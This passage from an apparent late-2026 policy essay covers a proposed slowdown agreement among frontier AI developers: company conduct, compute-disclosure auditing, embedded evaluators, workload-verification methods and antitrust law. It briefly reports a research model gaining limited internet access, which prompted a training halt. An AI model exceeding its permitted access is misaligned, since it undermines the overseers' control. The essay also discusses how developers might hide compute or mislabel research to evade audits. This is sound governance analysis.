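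Other laggards might want something similar, such as a share of profits or cheap access to the leader's models. Such payments would attract suspicion because cartels make them too. Chinese developers would be harder to persuade, since an agreement among American companies gives them a chance to catch up without requiring anything of them.

### What the companies have done since September

OpenAI has the strongest record of stopping. On September 11, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Siddiqui reported that the company had paused some training runs, and that Altman had told employees it might coordinate a slowdown with other developers, though they might refuse. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a longer halt, from September 20 to October 1, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the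 internet. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests.

The rest of the autumn looked much like a race. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On November 18 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The next day Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public in the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

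The government did not push the companies to slow down. On September 29 President Trump hosted technology leaders at the White House on terms that Basu (2026) sums up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord there on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It has no penalties and doesn't mention speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. In his model, extra safety work loses some of its benefit because companies respond to lower risk by racing harder. If every developer raised safety work from 5% of its compute to 25%, research would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

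This evidence isn't enough to conclude that the September statements were insincere. Models released in the autumn relied heavily on research from before September, so they are weak evidence of whether research has slowed since. Anthropic signed the $517 billion of compute agreements before Amodei's essay, and it can use the chips to serve customers. More importantly, both halves of the payoff table imply that companies will race without an agreement, so an executive who sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would have released many of the same models as one who was only pretending.

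The shelved model is better evidence of sincerity because OpenAI gave something up by shelving it. Even so, a company has ordinary commercial reasons not to sell a product that fails its own safety tests, and OpenAI released a successor within about two months. All of its known halts followed particular safety problems. They show that a leading developer can stop work and survive, but none is an example of a company slowing down because it had agreed to.

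The record shows that the executives' statements did not give the companies enough confidence in one another to slow down much. Figures for how each developer divided its compute before and after September would reveal more about their intentions than release dates do. If the share going to capabilities R&D had fallen at several companies at once, that would be good evidence of restraint. If it had risen, the talk of pacing would be hard to take seriously.

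## Checking that each developer keeps to the limit

A developer's figures for how it divides its compute will reassure its rivals only if an outsider can check them. The inspector has to establish how much compute the developer has, what it was used for, and how capable the resulting models are. Lifland (2026) says in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every kind of pacing limit depends on establishing the first two, even if the limit doesn't mention compute. To confirm that Anthropic is keeping to its 14-day wait, for example, an inspector has to know what is running on all of the company's chips and that the company has no others.

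### Counting the chips

The amount of compute is the easiest of the three to check. Unlike an algorithm, which anyone can copy in seconds, an AI chip has to be made in a factory, and very few companies can make one. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Frontier developers need these chips in large numbers, in data centers that are hard to hide. An inspector can therefore compare a developer's own count of its chips with the records of chip sellers, data center owners and power companies.

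Inspectors can use a site's power draw to roughly check the number of chips a developer declares. Suppose a site draws 140 megawatts, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. That is enough power for about 100,000 chips. If the developer has declared 80,000, inspectors should ask what is using the other 28 megawatts.

Checking is harder because developers often use chips they don't own. Anthropic, for instance, rents data center capacity from SpaceXAI. Under a reporting system described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm that notice before granting access. Inspectors would then have two records of the same chips from companies with different interests. The board warns that developers could still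 rent capacity in countries outside the system.

It is harder to tell what the chips were used for. A developer can use the same chip to train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and the chip looks the same from the outside.

A limit on capability is even harder to check. The UN brief points out that even developers can't directly verify many properties of their own models, and that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything to another party. Inspectors can test a model, but a test mainly shows the minimum it can do, because a model that fails may succeed with better instructions or more time. Developers usually want high scores, so they have a reason to get the best out of their models. Under a capability limit they would want low scores, so inspectors would have to draw out the model's best performance themselves.

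### From a log of every job to a public figure

The most detailed plan for checking how developers use their chips is the AI Futures Project's compute disclosure scheme, which Larsen and Dean set out in four steps.

The developer logs every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip and who ran the job. For a research job, it also logs the code and datasets. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies the agent and any further jobs and agents that the job started. This lets an auditor trace a chain of automated research even if no human looked at each step. For a customer's conversation, the developer logs which model answered, how much text it processed and whether the developer will train on the result. The log includes the transcript unless the customer's contract forbids the developer to keep one.

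To classify its compute, the developer converts its chip-hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities R&D and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers. The conversion ratio can considerably change the share that counts as capabilities R&D. Suppose a developer uses 100 new chips for capabilities R&D and 300 old ones to serve customers. If a new chip counts as three old ones, capabilities R&D takes 50% of the compute, but if it counts as two, the share is only 40%. Larsen and Dean therefore want developers to publish their conversion ratios.

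Sorting the jobs requires a definition of capabilities work, and any definition will leave some projects on the boundary. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and very hard to get around. They prefer to leave out some safety research and product development so that developers can still use compute for those. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. They also leave out activities that use very little compute.

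*Publication.* The developer publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. This is Larsen and Dean's example of a developer before and after it slows its research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' use that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
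| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A limit would cover the first two rows, which together fall from 66% to 20%. Idle chips, which include spares, chips down for repair and new racks not yet switched on, also need checking. If a developer reported 15% for research and 7% idle but secretly used the idle chips for research, the real research share would be 22%.

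An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides this work into two parts: confirming that the developer used its visible compute as claimed, and confirming that it has no hidden compute. Even if the auditor had a perfect log of 90% of a company's chips, the hidden 10% would be enough to break a 15% cap by a wide margin.

Larsen and Dean also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer did not count as capabilities work, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. If "other research" takes 11% of a developer's total compute, and 1% of the total is capabilities work mislabeled as "other research", each draw has a one in 11 chance of hitting the mislabeled work. The chance that the sample includes some of it is then 1 − (10/11)³⁰, or 94%. If readers would recognize mislabeled work from only one in five descriptions of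 it, the chance of exposure falls to 42% per report, but reaches nearly 90% after four reports, or eight weeks. This assumes that each description gives readers a fresh chance to notice, but readers who miss the mislabeling once may well miss it again.

A false report should also carry penalties. Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to documents that carry real liability, such as financial filings. Anthropic already has to make such filings because it sold shares to the public. Liability would make chief executives and boards examine their own companies more closely, if only to be sure they weren't signing something false. Larsen and Dean don't expect liability to stop an executive who is willing to lie or a group of employees who deceive their own leaders.

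### What a 6% error means for a 15% cap

Larsen and Dean consider their basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give developers a strong incentive to get around it. Its main weak points are compute that a developer uses elsewhere and capabilities work that the developer labels as something else. Both can grow without anyone lying outright, as teams look for ways to keep working under the limit. Larsen and Dean argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if developers tried hard to beat the system.

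An error of "6%" could mean 6 percentage points of the company's total compute or 6% of the figure that it reports. The difference is large:

| Meaning of the 6% | Real share if the developer reports 15% | Excess research chips, out of 2 million in total | Real share if the developer reports 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of all compute | Up to 21% | 120,000 | Up to 9.1% |
| Percent of the reported share | Up to 15.9% | 18,000 | Up to 3.3% |

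The first meaning seems more likely, since a developer can hide or mislabel any of its compute, and the amount it hides or mislabels has no particular connection to the share it reports. A developer could then do 40% more research than a 15% cap allows. The cap would still reduce research considerably, from 64% of compute to 21%, a threefold cut instead of the 4.3-fold cut that the agreement called for. To be confident that the real share was no higher than 15%, the members could limit the reported share to 9%.

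The same error matters much more when the cap is lower. Holding research compute constant could mean lowering the cap to about 3.1% after two years. An error of 6 points would then let a developer use nearly three times as much research compute as the cap allows. Auditing that is accurate enough in the first year of an agreement could therefore be useless by the third, unless it improves as the cap falls.

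Both meanings concern an audit that nobody has done yet. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they have little confidence in any particular detail. The 6% is best treated as a target for auditors to test, perhaps by having one team hide research in a company's logs while another tries to find it.

Auditors can also accuse a developer that has done nothing wrong. If five developers each publish 26 reports a year, auditors have 130 to check. A method that wrongly finds a violation in 1% of honest reports would produce about one false accusation a year, which could wreck an agreement that relies on retaliation. If a second, independent check wrongly confirmed only one in 20 of these, a false accusation would get through about once in 15 years. Requiring both checks to agree would also miss some real violations. If each check catches 80% of them, the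 two together catch 64%, but a developer that keeps cheating for two reporting periods still has an 87% chance of getting caught.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators embedded in a company might find out why it ran an experiment and what its staff said about it afterwards, which logs can't show. Amodei, who promised such evaluators employee-like access in September, called them the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. They would help assess how the company trained its models as well as how the finished models behaved. He compared them to bank supervisors, government officials who sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff.

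Anthropic began to keep the promise about a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that the company provides their workspace and equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to leave out some sensitive information.

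In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters directly for pacing. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible explanations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain even with access to it.

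Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to anything. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a few days after Amodei's promise, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would probably force METR to step aside.

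METR's lack of authority is the most serious problem for a pacing agreement. Anthropic could end METR's access after an embarrassing finding, whereas a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave. Ending access would be noticed and would hurt Anthropic's reputation. That risk may be enough to deter the company while it wants to look careful, but probably not if it were about to lose the race to a rival. In November, Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, along with testing and auditing. Such a law could give evaluators the authority they lack. It would not by itself give METR more people or cut its social ties, although a regulator could set rules on both.

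Six people are also too few to read a frontier developer's logs. They would be more useful for following up on audit findings, such as a large project with a vague description, because they can ask the researchers who work on it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

Altman said in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and companies that signed the White House accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord's wording is much looser than Amodei's. A company could satisfy it by hiring an auditor for a few weeks a year, and the auditor might never see research done the rest of the time. An agreement on pace would need to specify the same access for evaluators at every company, since each company will want to know that its rivals'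 evaluators can see as much as its own.

### What works now and what needs research

Outside evaluations and audited logs both depend on the developer's cooperation, so researchers have also looked for methods that would work against a developer determined to cheat. The most thorough survey is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by RAND, a policy research organization. It draws on 18 expert interviews and covers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

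They divide the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that the resulting models have the required properties, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. Six layers of checking could contribute to these tasks:

| Layer | What it would do | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep trustworthy records of a chip's work | Some exist; unsolved problems remain, and insecure chips may need replacing |
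| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could be added to existing chips; devices and analysis need development |
| Physical sensors | Measure power use and similar signals | Could be added to existing chips; methods need development |
| Whistleblower programs | Let employees report violations safely | Ready to set up |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Simple, with precedents |
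| National intelligence | Look for hidden projects and false claims | Already in use for other agreements |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, and that using several would protect against the failure of any one. But they expect that a determined cheater could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, although nobody knows how much assurance.

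A whistleblower program works better when more people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 3% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 78%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance falls to 14%. Whistleblowing is the verification method most ready now, but it may become weaker as AI takes over research, and logs of the agents' actions will have to make up for the missing human witnesses.

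The UN Scientific Advisory Board is somewhat more optimistic about the near term. It says inspectors can verify, now or soon, how much compute there is, where it is, how it is divided between training and use, where training data came from, and whether developers comply with safety tests. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about cooperation. The board agrees that rivals without trust or access would need more secure hardware, and that sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install widely. Experts' estimates for hardware that could verify agreements between countries range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

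In the meantime, the board would start with self-reporting and records that are difficult to falsify. For example, each log entry could have a digital fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an auditor every day, the auditor can later tell whether an old entry was changed, because the fingerprints will no longer match. This method would not detect an entry that was false when it was first made.

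Hardware checks were still not ready in December 2026. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work. A pace limit needs those tools more than a pause does, because the data centers stay open throughout. Companies within one country are easier to check than rival states, since a government can demand their records and punish them for lying.

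### Telling training from serving

If a company says that 51% of its chips are answering customers' questions, an inspector can't confirm this by walking through the data center, because the machines look the same whatever they are running.

Training and serving use electricity differently. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the difference with a coil that senses the current to a chip from outside. He recorded 23.4 hours of a chip idling, training models and serving them, then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, idling and serving. Anything that looked different would raise an alarm, so the inspector would not need to know in advance how a developer might cheat.

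The test flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When he alternated hidden training with declared serving, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or 190 a minute. Inspectors could still pick out a large training run, because it would set off thousands of alarms within seconds of one another. This works if false alarms on different chips are unrelated, but a software update that changed power use across the whole site might look very much like a training run.

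The method also depends on an accurate sample of permitted work. If the sample leaves out some of that work, the monitor raises obvious false alarms. Without any recordings of idle chips, for example, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that a chip was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is collecting the sample, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training without ever raising a false alarm. Inspectors would have to control the sampling closely, perhaps by running programs they had chosen themselves.

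Other researchers have tried to measure a chip's activity by giving it work to do. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) takes this approach because current chips provide little trustworthy information about their own use, and a skilled owner can modify them. The tasks include calculations that run in parallel, calculations that have to run one after another, and the large matrix multiplications that AI relies on. The time a chip takes to complete them gives some indication of how busy it is.

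Even a perfect detector of training would miss some of the work that improves models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before the developer updates it, and making those attempts is much like serving a customer. AI agents that write research code also do the same kind of computation as agents that write code for customers. Larsen and Dean count both kinds of work as capabilities R&D when their purpose is to improve models. Inspectors can't determine that purpose from electrical signals, so they need the logs to find out who asked for the work and where the results went.

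They can then check the logs by repeating a sample of the work. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, trusted chips outside the developer's control rerun parts of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. Sensors measure power use across the data center, and inspectors check that the declared jobs add up to the expected total. A developer that labeled research as customer service would have to invent customer jobs that produced the right output and used the right amount of compute, which is much harder than changing a label.

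A public total wouldn't allow any of this. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* casts doubt on whether verifying only the total compute behind a model, or the split between training and serving, would be enough. The published shares are useful to rivals and the public, but an auditor needs data on the individual jobs behind them.

### Better methods and unchanged totals

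A compute audit could miss progress that comes from better algorithms, even if no developer cheats. If a developer keeps its research at 15% of compute and finds a training method that is three times as efficient, its next disclosure will look the same as the last one.

Researchers need compute to find such methods, so a cap on research also reduces the number of discoveries that inspectors have to look for. Westover and Sheffield can safely ignore work that uses very little compute only if ideas take a lot of compute to test before they are worth much. That is probably true of most ideas at the frontier, but a few may be exceptions.

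Measuring capability would reveal some of the rest. Suppose a new model is as good as last year's methods could have produced with six times as much compute, but the logs show that the developer only doubled its training compute. Better methods or hidden compute must account for the remaining factor of three. Evaluators could train small models with the old and new methods and compare the results, much as Patel and Han did with public methods. If the new methods were three times as efficient, they would account for the whole factor of three. If they were only 1.5 times as efficient, a factor of two would remain unexplained.

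The evaluators could use the unexplained part to decide where to look. They could ask to see the experiments behind the new method, and a developer that had really discovered it should have plenty of records. The unexplained part wouldn't prove that the developer had cheated, because some methods work much better in large models than in small ones.

Combining the three kinds of evidence helps because a disclosure can miss a discovery, and a capability test can't distinguish a discovery from hidden chips. A developer would have trouble making its chips, logs and models all consistent with the same false account. Even so, evaluators will usually learn about a discovery after it has happened. To prevent sudden jumps in capability, an agreement would have to require developers to report important discoveries before using them in a large training run.

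### Inspecting without giving away secrets

Inspectors often most need the evidence that a developer's rivals would most like to have. Anthropic lists compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish. For instance, competitors could infer from a sudden rise in the share of its compute spent on research that it was preparing a new model. Code and training methods would be far more valuable to them.

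Full openness could defeat the purpose of an agreement, because an audit that published each company's best methods would speed up the others. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable justification, though also a convenient one for hiding embarrassing evidence. If outsiders trust the auditor, they can rely on the overall shares and the auditor's opinion without seeing how the company trains its models.

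Companies that don't trust one auditor could use a technical system that limits what anyone learns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief describes one option, confidential computing, which is a feature of the newest chips. A developer supplies a model, an evaluator supplies a secret test, and both agree on the code that will run the test. Each learns the result without seeing what the other supplied. Some forms of checking could already use confidential computing, although the board doubts that it would withstand every method of attack available to a government.

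*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar arrangement for auditing a whole data center. Network taps collect data from the developer's machines and pass it to a sealed computing environment. The environment checks the data and releases only a report in a format both sides agreed on in advance. The report might confirm that research stayed below 15% without revealing what the research was. Neither side has to trust the digital parts of the system, because the design relies on repeating calculations, cross-checking the results and physically watching the equipment.

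The board also suggests that the parties build and guard neutral data centers together. These would suit the most sensitive tests, but moving a frontier model into one creates another place from which someone could steal it. Inspection equipment has the same drawback, because a device that can read all the traffic between a developer's chips would be a very attractive target for spies. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to examine such devices thoroughly and restrict what they can do.

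None of these systems can stop human evaluators from taking what they learn to a competitor. An evaluator who spends a year inside Anthropic and then joins OpenAI will have a good idea of which experiments worked at Anthropic. Companies could require a waiting period before evaluators join a competitor, and split each sensitive project among several evaluators. Splitting projects would make it harder for an evaluator to steal a method, but also harder to notice that two innocent-looking projects were parts of the same forbidden one.

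## How antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

To make a slowdown work, developers have to agree on a precise limit, check one another and punish violations. These steps also create evidence that competitors have agreed to hold back their products, and American law can treat such an agreement as a crime whatever their reasons. The legal risk therefore depends heavily on what the companies promise one another.

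### Two tests for agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, the ban would outlaw most business contracts, since a bakery that promises all its bread to one shop can't sell it to another. In 1911 the Supreme Court limited it to unreasonable restraints. Courts now have two main ways to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

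Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm, such as higher prices or worse products. The defendants then have to show a competitive benefit, such as a new product that none of them could have made alone. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases can take years, and defendants win most of them.

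Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain types of agreements without considering their benefits, because those types almost always harm competition. Price fixing is the standard example. Agreements to limit output are another, because a smaller supply usually raises prices. If three developers agreed not to release new models before June and a court applied the per se rule, they could not defend themselves by showing that their prices stayed low or that the models were unsafe in March.

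Courts reserve the per se rule for "naked" restraints, which have no purpose except to limit competition. They apply the rule of reason to a restraint that is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. Two developers that test each other's unreleased models could probably agree to hold them back until the tests end. If they agreed on the same delay without any joint work, the agreement would look like a naked restraint.

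A criminal antitrust conviction can mean a fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months, they would have lost $240 million and could recover $720 million. Any one of the companies in the agreement could have to pay the whole amount.

### A coordinated pause, step by step

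In June 2026, Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applied these tests to a coordinated pause. Anthropic had already said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Such a pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court considered it an output restriction, it would be illegal per se.

He uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the risk changes with the design. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

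Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure alone, because there is no agreement. A formal agreement is much riskier. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work. If Google's model failed in March and took four months to fix, OpenAI might have to hold back a similar model that had passed.

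Separate contracts are only a partial defense. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that Apple had organized a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. Developers that signed with an auditor only because they expected their rivals to sign too could face a similar argument.

Felstead argues that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The same applies to a pace limit, since a published schedule and audited reports every two weeks would give plaintiffs most of the evidence they would need.

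Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, doubts that a court would accept safety as a benefit to competition, even if it applied the rule of reason. A company that would eventually win still has to consider years of litigation, including class actions and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even when federal officials decide not to. Felstead warns that fear of litigation could also deter joint safety tests and information sharing, which are much easier to defend than a pause. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that other American specialists were also worried about a collective slowdown.

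### Can safety justify a restraint?

The main obstacle to such an agreement is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It accepted that competition might sometimes have bad results, but held that Congress had already chosen competition and that judges could not reconsider that choice industry by industry.

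In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the engineers' ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether price competition made buildings dangerous, a question the trial court had also left open. This suggests that better evidence of danger wouldn't save an agreement among AI developers to slow down. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about college athletes, the Court repeated that people who want to put other social goals ahead of competition should go to Congress.

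The precedent has limits because the engineers had banned price discussions for every project, however simple, while a pace limit would not restrict prices and would apply only to a few unusually powerful systems. Felstead also acknowledges that a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never bought it. However, the engineers' case also involved a risk to outsiders, since a collapsing bridge can kill people who didn't hire the engineer.

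A better defense would begin by arguing that the per se rule shouldn't apply. Felstead illustrates that rule with a passage from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), but the Court declined to apply it there, even though colleges had limited the number of football games on television. The Court reasoned that sports leagues can't exist without some cooperation. The colleges still lost under the rule of reason.

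AI developers could argue that a limit on research doesn't clearly reduce output. In Larsen and Dean's illustration of a research cap, customers could get 2.7 times as much service from existing models while waiting longer for better ones. Judges have little experience with such an agreement, and they are supposed to use the per se rule only for kinds of restraint they know well. The plaintiffs would answer that the agreement is an old kind of restraint in a new industry. In a 1982 case about doctors' fees, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that an industry should get special treatment because it is new to the courts.

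Under the rule of reason, the developers could try to argue that safety benefits competition. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to customers, who discount the future by 10% a year, and each year has a 10% chance of a disaster that closes the market for good. The market's total value to customers is about 100/(0.10 + 0.10) = 500. A pact that lowers the yearly value to 80 but halves the risk to 5% raises the total to about 80/(0.05 + 0.10) = 533. On these numbers, customers gain from the pact even without counting the disaster's harm to anyone else.

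This argument doesn't require the court to value safety above competition, but it depends on a risk that nobody can measure well. If the pact cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the total would fall from 909 to 762. A judge would have to choose between the two sides' forecasts of disaster and would probably be reluctant to do so.

Lower courts have sometimes considered similar arguments. In 1983 a federal appeals court allowed the American Medical Association to defend its boycott of chiropractors by showing that it had a genuine, reasonable concern for scientific patient care and couldn't have met that concern in a way that restricted competition less. The association eventually failed to prove this.

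Antitrust experts disagree about whether safety can count in an agreement's favor. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects their anonymous answers to a question about AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most thought existing law could handle such agreements without an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One thought *Professional Engineers* arguably ruled out weighing competitive harm against benefits such as safety. Another, who did trust the rule of reason, warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The majority view doesn't assure developers that a slowdown would be legal, because someone can trust courts to tell genuine safety cooperation from a cartel and still expect them to treat a slowdown as a cartel.

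### Carmakers that cleaned up slowly

The closest cases about slowing technology involve cars. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. For example, they had allegedly agreed to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year, although they could have installed them for 1966. They met the earlier date only after the state approved devices from other manufacturers.

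The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, forbade them to jointly restrict the development of pollution controls or swap confidential information about them. No court decided whether the allegations were true, so the case isn't a binding precedent. But the case does show that the government was willing to treat a joint delay as an antitrust violation even without an agreement on prices.

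The European Commission went further in July 2021, when it fined the Volkswagen group and BMW €875 million in total for a cartel with Daimler that limited exhaust cleaning in diesel cars. The companies' cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far cars should travel between refills. They also shared sensitive information, so each knew that the others wouldn't try to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development.

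Both groups of carmakers were holding back a technology that would have protected the public, while AI developers say that slowing down would protect the public, which gives them a much better justification. Pollution made the carmakers' conduct look worse, but their alleged offense was agreeing not to compete, and an agreement among AI developers could have the same defect.

The contrast could also be weaker in practice. A research cap that covered some safety work could delay a protective technology. And if developers adopted a shared safety test and agreed that nobody would do more than it required, their agreement would be much like the German carmakers'. Any common standard should be a minimum that each company is free to exceed.

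The Commission objected to only part of what the German companies had discussed. It told them they could standardize the opening for AdBlue, discuss the fluid's quality and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. The AI equivalents might be a common format for incident reports or shared tools for testing models.

### The European exemption

The Commission fined the carmakers under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to limit the pace of scaling fits that description well. If an agreement is restrictive by its nature, the Commission doesn't have to prove an actual effect on prices or output.

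However, Article 101 has an exemption that the American per se rule lacks. Even a seriously restrictive agreement is lawful if the companies can show that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
4. The companies still face competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

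In 2000, for example, the European Commission granted an antitrust exemption to an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The manufacturers accounted for more than 90% of European sales. The Commission expected buyers to recover the higher prices through lower electricity bills, and it estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

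The washing machine agreement is a more encouraging example for AI developers than the car case, because competitors withdrew products for the public's benefit. But washing machine buyers saved money, whereas AI customers would wait longer for better models in exchange for a lower risk of disaster. The Commission's 2023 guidelines let companies count a benefit to society if the people who receive it overlap substantially with the product's buyers. AI has more than a billion users, so that overlap would be easy to show, but the size of the benefit would be much harder to prove.

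Under the third condition, developers would have to explain why each couldn't slow down alone. They would have a good answer if a company that did so would lose customers without slowing the frontier. A limit on research alone would meet the fourth condition more easily than a limit on everything, because companies would still compete on price, service, reliability and safety.

Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the four conditions for an exemption from Article 101, and they bear the burden of proof if anyone challenges them. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that when an agreement is restrictive by its nature, companies can't avoid these conditions by citing some other legitimate aim. Article 101 would still apply to a deal made in California if the companies carried it out in Europe, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. European law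 is more open to a safety argument than American law, but developers would have to prove that argument with evidence they don't yet have.

### The lawsuit of September 18

Six days after Amodei's first essay appeared, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini.

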